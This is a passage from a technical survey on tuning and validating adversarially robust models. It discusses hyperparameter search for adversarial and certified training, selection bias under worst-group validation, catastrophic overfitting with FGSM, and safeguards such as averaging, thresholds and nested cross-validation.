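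Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, evaluated 19,208 configurations on three image datasets, which took about 50,000 GPU-hours. Each configuration could divide its epochs between ordinary and adversarial training. They picked the best configuration by clean error, by robust error and by the mean of the two. Letting the learning rate, momentum and batch size differ between the two phases lowered clean error by 9%, robust error by 5% and their mean by 6% on average. A search that copies its settings from ordinary training may therefore underrate adversarial training, whichever of these errors it uses.

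They also tested whether adversarial training with weaker attacks, which takes less compute, can identify good settings for training with stronger ones. On ImageNet, errors after training with weaker attacks had a correlation above 0.95 with errors after training with 20-step PGD. Outside ImageNet, the correlation fell as low as 0.53 with single-step attacks. By the disagreement formula given earlier, training with the weaker and stronger attacks would rank about 10% of random pairs of settings differently at a correlation of 0.95, and 32% at 0.53. Training with weaker attacks is good for discarding poor settings, but the remaining ones need to be compared using the full attack. The longest runs lasted only 16 epochs, so these results provide little evidence about overfitting late in training.

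### Certified training

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses mathematical bounds to train networks whose robustness a program can prove. The simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and a toy network adds them, replaces a negative sum with zero and subtracts the result from 2. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the next value between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2, so the output can't be negative whatever the attacker does within those limits. For a classifier, similar bounds can prove that the correct class always scores highest. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof.

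Newer methods mostly combine these intervals with PGD attacks or use tighter bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, suspected that their advantage over IBP came partly from weak baselines. Earlier papers often quoted rivals' results instead of rerunning them, although the programs that produced the proofs and their time limits differed. Mao and colleagues retrained IBP and five newer methods with one codebase, tuned all of them and certified them in the same way. The table shows, in percentage points of certified accuracy, how much IBP improved and how far the best newer method led it:

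| Dataset and budget | IBP's improvement | Lead in the literature | Lead after retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.14 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 1.95 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, retuned IBP beats every result previously published for the newer methods. The newer methods' advantage there, measured as a relative difference in certified error, shrinks from 8.15% to 2.48%. Their large leads on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny-ImageNet mostly remain. Of the 25 effects relative to IBP, four change sign, three of them on MNIST at 0.3. After retuning, all four are smaller than 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between random seeds, so they are better read as ties.

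Better code accounts for some of IBP's improvement. On MNIST at 0.3, the old settings gave 93.18% in the new codebase, compared with 93.10% in the literature, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn against treating the effects of code and tuning as fully separate, because fixing the code also made new settings available to tune.

Their comparison may still slightly favor the newer methods, which have extra settings to tune and therefore more candidates to choose from. They certified the models on validation images that had also helped guide the choice of regularization, so the accuracies may be a little high. Either problem could matter for a lead of 0.13 points but could not plausibly account for a lead of eight.

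## Overfitting the worst-case validation score

A low worst-case validation error can be misleading for two reasons. Validation data is finite, so the best score is probably due partly to luck. A variant can also handle every perturbation on the validation list and still fail under others. More validation data reduces the effect of luck, but it can't reveal a weakness to perturbations missing from the list.

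### The best of many noisy scores

Luck can matter a lot on Waterbirds, where the rarest training images show waterbirds on land. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) reports 831 images in the smallest group across the whole dataset, and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists 56 of these in the training set. The other 775 are split between the validation set of 1,199 images and the test set of 5,794. If the group makes up the same share of both, about 133 are in the validation set.

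Suppose a variant classifies 85% of all such images correctly. Its accuracy on 133 of them has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 133), or 3.1 percentage points. Among 50 equally good variants whose scores vary independently, the highest score is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high. The selected variant therefore seems 92% accurate instead of 85%, a selection bias of 7 points. If the score is based on all 1,199 images, the standard error falls to 1.0 point and the bias to 2.3.

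Taking the worst group has the opposite effect. The validation set also has about 133 waterbirds on water. If a variant is right 85% of the time on both groups, the lower of its two scores averages 1.7 points below 85%. The best of 50 such scores is about 3.8 points above 85%. A worst-group score therefore tends to understate how good any single variant is but overstate how good the selected one is. The maximum of several noisy fault errors behaves the same way. Taking the maximum has less effect if the program applies every fault to the same examples, because hard examples then raise all the errors together.

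Selection bias is smaller in practice because all the variants in a pool are scored on the same 133 images, so much of the noise cancels when researchers compare them. If the scores of any two variants have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if each variant makes 20 mistakes and any two share 16 of them, ρ is about 0.76 and the bias falls from 7 points to 3.4.

If the variants are equally good, selection bias does little harm as long as nobody reports the winner's validation score as its accuracy. When they differ, noise also leads to worse choices. The correlation between a variant's score and its true accuracy is τ/√(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard error of a score and τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across the pool. If σ and τ are both 3.1 points, the correlation is 0.71. The best of 50 variants is then about 7.0 points above the pool's average,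 but the selected one is only 4.9 points above it. If σ were 1.0 point instead, the selected variant would be 6.6 points above average.

Selecting by clean validation can therefore give better worst-group accuracy than selecting by worst-group validation. In this example, that happens if the clean score's correlation with true worst-group accuracy is above 0.71. This is unlikely when a spurious feature is strong, but more plausible when there are many tiny groups.

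Perturbed scores in forecasting are less noisy because the samples are larger. When Windmann and colleagues redrew the test windows and faults, the seven forecasters' ranking by worst-case error stayed similar on every dataset, with rank correlations of at least 0.86. Variants of a single architecture are harder to separate. On the Beijing data, the average shift of 0.016 between redraws would grow to about 0.03 with the smaller validation sample, and several of the near-tied PatchTST variants described earlier differ by less than that.

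### Long searches and flexible methods

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tracked overfitting during a hyperparameter search. They drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and fitted a kernel classifier, which compares new inputs with training examples, to each one. An optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters to lower the error in four-fold cross-validation, which validates on each quarter of the data in turn after training on the other three. On average, the validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

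In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot kept one training set and chose the settings separately with each of 100 validation sets of 64 examples. The score was unbiased for any fixed setting, yet the chosen models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 validation examples, the choices were much closer to the best settings. They conclude that a selection score's variance matters at least as much as its bias. By that standard, a slightly biased score can be better than an unbiased one that varies more.

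Methods with many settings can more easily overfit the validation score. On 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple kernel, with one scale for all features, to a flexible one with a separate scale for each feature. The flexible kernel can match the simple one by setting all its scales equal, so with perfect selection it would never do worse. Yet on eight of the 13 datasets, it had a better selection score but a higher test error. On the heart dataset, which has 170 training examples and 13 features, its selection score (a sum of squared validation errors) was 37.0 against 42.6 for the simple kernel, but its test error was 22.8% against 16.7%.

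The same can happen to a robustness method whose pool includes every baseline variant, and each extra setting makes it more likely that the method beats the baseline on validation data but does worse on test data. The bias also doesn't cancel when researchers compare methods by the same scores they used for selection. Cawley and Talbot warn that such comparisons favor the methods that overfit most.

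### Robust to one attack only

A larger sample doesn't help if a variant has learned to withstand the validation attack and nothing else. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse described in the previous section, is the clearest example. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, identified it while studying training with FGSM, the single-step attack. FGSM changes an image by

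δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

This moves almost every color value up or down by exactly ε. A network trained only on such images gets no examples of smaller changes, and it can learn to resist the full-sized changes while remaining vulnerable to smaller ones. Wong and colleagues found that starting the attack from a random point within the budget largely solves the problem, because the training images then cover more of the allowed region.

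They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of the attack and a budget of 8/255, then tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
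| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Random, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93 | 40.38 |

If validation results matched these, clean validation would pick the random start with a step of 16/255 by 0.03 points, even though that variant has no robustness. That step is twice the budget, so it pushes every value to the edge of the allowed range wherever the attack starts, which removes the benefit of the random start.

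Validating under FGSM would not have caught the failure either. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run that collapsed around epoch 13. Test accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped, while training and test accuracy under FGSM both jumped. The weak attack thus made the collapsed network look better even on images not used in training. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same pattern against a stronger PGD attack, at about epoch 30 for FGSM training and epoch 180 for a faster variant. A short trial run could easily miss such a late collapse.

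Changing the attack reveals the problem even without new images. Wong and colleagues stopped training early based on PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images. This recovered 39 to 40% accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy was only about 71%. The random start with a smaller step did better on both measures, so it's better to correct the training attack than to rely on early stopping.

A stronger attack, with fifty steps from each of ten starting points, takes 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Attacking 1,000 validation images this way takes as many gradient computations as ten epochs of FGSM attacks on 50,000 training images. Ten-step PGD from one starting point takes only a fifth of an epoch's computations for the same 1,000 images, and the runs above suggest that this is enough to detect a collapse. Researchers can run the ten-step attack after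 every epoch and use the stronger one only on the final candidates.

PGD can also fail, for example when its step size is unsuitable or the model's gradients are uninformative. AutoAttack, the standard response, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. The settings are fixed, so researchers can't make a defense look strong by tuning the attack badly, but an image that resists every attack can require thousands of evaluations of the network. Pan and Yao choose checkpoints with ten-step PGD and use AutoAttack for the final comparison, which seems sensible.

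Even AutoAttack can miss a successful perturbation. Exact verification finds one whenever it exists, but it works only for small networks. Wong and colleagues verified two small digit classifiers at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and found accuracies of 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Under a PGD attack, the same networks had scored 97.5% and 97.7%. The attack overstated robustness by as much as one percentage point and ranked the two networks in the opposite order, although the differences between the networks are too small to matter in either case. At a budget of 0.3, verification would have taken too long.

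### Matched and held-out perturbations

A selection rule can overfit to sensor faults and image corruptions even though they don't adapt to the model. Validation is matched if it uses the same kinds of perturbation as the final test, and held-out if it uses different kinds. Matched validation suits someone who knows which faults will occur. It is weaker evidence about unexpected faults, because the selected variant may have a quirk that helps only with the kinds used in validation.

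For example, a worst-case rule that didn't include spikes could have picked one of the four PatchTST variants that were fragile to them, no matter how many windows it used. Windmann and colleagues' worst-case rule appears to be matched, meaning that it used the same eight fault types as their test. If so, its results don't show how the variants it picks would handle other faults.

Training perturbations can also be too similar to the test perturbations, even when the two lists are separate. Windmann and colleagues' training faults are linear and nonlinear drift, two kinds of scaling, two kinds of trimming, and packet loss. Training on drift prepares a model well for a constant offset in the test, training on scaling for attenuation (which shrinks a channel's swings), and training on packet loss for missing data. None of the training faults closely resembles the noise in the test.

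The results fit this pattern of resemblance. Fault augmentation lowered the worst degradation ratio on Traffic with all three random seeds, and missing data was the worst fault there for six of the seven forecasters. On the Beijing and wind-turbine data, where noise was most often the worst fault, the effect of augmentation changed sign between seeds. The datasets also differ in forecast horizon and number of channels, so this evidence is only suggestive, but faults listed under different names can still be similar.

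ImageNet-C, a widely used set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, has 15 corruptions for testing and four others for validation. Keeping them separate prevents direct tuning on the test corruptions. However, the validation corruptions include speckle noise, which resembles the Gaussian noise in the test, so a method that specializes in noise can still benefit.

The right list of faults also depends on the task. Windmann and colleagues used seven readings from an electrical transformer and varied only what the models had to predict. When the models forecast all seven readings 96 hours ahead, the worst fault for each of the seven forecasters was either stuck sensors or missing data. When they forecast only the oil temperature, it was either noise or attenuation. A list based on the first task that left out noise and attenuation would miss every forecaster's worst fault on the second.

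Researchers can check for this overfitting by leaving out one fault at a time. With eight faults, they select a variant by its worst error over seven, measure its error under the eighth, and repeat for each fault. This requires no new training or predictions if they saved each variant's error under every fault. A variant that does well on the seven but badly on the eighth has probably specialized to the seven. Leaving out a whole class of faults, such as stuck sensors together with missing data, is a harder test because the remaining faults are less similar to the ones left out.

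Selecting on held-out perturbations is little better than picking at random if robustness to one corruption doesn't correlate with robustness to another, and D'Amour and colleagues couldn't detect such a correlation. When the likely faults are known, it makes more sense to validate on a broad list that includes them and save some unfamiliar faults for the final test. The main difficulty is devising enough faults that are both realistic and different from one another.

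### Averages, thresholds and nested validation

The easiest safeguard against a noisy minimum is to average accuracy over several of the worst groups. Mussard and colleagues tested this on photographs restyled with software so that each class appeared mostly in one visual style during training. With K classes and K styles, there are K² groups. They tuned SUBG on a texture dataset with three selection scores, doing 50 runs for each score and value of K. With four or more classes, selecting on the average of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than selecting on the single worst group. With eight classes, even overall accuracy was a slightly better selection score than worst-group accuracy.

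The small size of the groups probably explains much of this. Each group in the texture dataset has about 120 images, of which at most 24 or so are in the validation set. If a variant is right half the time on each of 64 groups, with 24 images per group, its lowest group score would be about 26% by chance alone. Mussard and colleagues also used a search that proposes new settings based on earlier scores, and those scores provide little guidance when many of them are erratic or close to zero.

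Averaging over the worst few groups needs no extra computation or labels, but it no longer selects for worst-group accuracy alone. On Waterbirds, which has four groups, averaging the three worst would favor a variant with accuracies of 60%, 95% and 95% on those groups over one with 80%, 80% and 82%, even though the first variant's worst-group accuracy is 20 points lower. The number of groups in the average should therefore be a small fraction of the total. The main result also comes from one method on one dataset, so three groups may not be the best number for other methods or datasets.

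Another safeguard is to ignore differences that noise could explain. Garg and colleagues build a tolerance of this kind into a tree-shaped classifier, which repeatedly separates the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. They use the tree's branches to estimate worst-group accuracy without group labels, and they stop adding levels when the estimate falls below

p* − 1.96 · √( p*(1 − p*) / n )

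Here p* is the best estimate so far and n is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. They then return to the level with the highest estimate. The tolerance keeps a small dip from ending the search too soon, but a tiny difference between estimates can still decide the final choice.

Garg and colleagues' results suggest that the depth rule as a whole makes little difference. Compared with always using two levels, it changed worst-group test accuracy by +0.2 points on Waterbirds, 0.0 on CelebA, +0.6 on a set of colored digits and −0.7 on a set of digits in which 8 is rare. The estimates of worst-group accuracy were also least reliable on that last dataset, where their rank correlation with the true values was 0.43, compared with 0.87 to 0.92 on the other three. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the tolerance.

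To limit overfitting in the final choice, researchers can name a default variant in advance, such as the one with the best clean score, and replace it only if another variant's worst-case score is higher by more than noise would explain. In the Waterbirds example, two variants with 20 mistakes each and 16 in common disagree on eight images. The standard error of the difference between them is √8 images, or 2.1 points, so a lead of 4.2 points would be convincing for a single challenger chosen beforehand. For the best of 49 challengers, the threshold should be about 7 points. Applying this threshold takes no extra computation, but it would reject most real improvements smaller than 7 points, and the pool may contain no larger ones.

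*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (Cory-Wright and Gómez, 2025) changes the selection score. It first shows that ordinary cross-validation can fail badly in a simulated regression problem. With 50 examples and 10 features, five-fold cross-validation chose a model whose test error was within 1.1% of the lowest available. With 10 examples and 50 features, the chosen model's test error was 31.7% above the lowest available and about ten times its validation error.

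Their remedy is to add a penalty for instability:

cross-validation error + λ · maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ | ℓ( f₋ⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢ ) − ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) |

The model f is trained on all the data, and f₋ⱼ on all the data except fold j. The penalty is the largest average change in loss from leaving out one fold. Its weight, λ, is chosen by nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection with each fold set aside in turn. On 13 real datasets, selecting models with this penalty lowered test error by an average of 4% for sparse linear regression and single decision trees. It made no difference for XGBoost, probably because XGBoost is already more stable.

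With five folds, this procedure needs 16 trained models per setting instead of the usual five: one with all the data, five that leave out one fold and ten that leave out two. Windmann and colleagues trained each setting only once, using 624 GPU-hours in total, so this procedure could take them up to 10,000. That would be hard to justify for a gain of 4%, though it may be worthwhile for small models that train in seconds.

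Nested validation can also measure performance without improving the choice. Cawley and Talbot repeat the entire selection for every new split of the data, so the measured error includes the harm from overfitting the selection score. They call this protocol unbiased, whereas Cory-Wright and Gómez say that nested errors are still optimistic. Both can be right, because the bias depends on how researchers use the outer score. It adds no selection bias when it measures one fixed procedure, but once researchers use it to choose λ, they can overfit it like any other selection score. With five outer folds, the search in the forecasting benchmark would take about 3,100 GPU-hours.

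### A final untouched test

Averages, thresholds and nesting all account for luck in the validation scores. They don't protect against a perturbation missing from the list, and they don't replace a final test that wasn't used for selection.

A final test can be noisy too. The Waterbirds test set has about 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy of 85% on them has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a one-point difference between methods could be noise. Results also depend on the split. Cawley and Talbot compared two classifiers on 100 random splits of one dataset, and the one that was better on average did worse on 36 of them. Testing on several splits is more reliable, but each split needs its own search.

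The final test of a method chosen by worst-case validation should include the listed perturbations and some that nobody used in training or selection. If the method beats its baseline only on the listed ones, it has probably specialized in them. In adversarial training, the final attack should be stronger than the one used for selection.

An untouched test works only once, which is its main drawback. If researchers are disappointed by the result and go back to pick another variant, the unfamiliar faults have become validation faults, and the next final test needs new faults.
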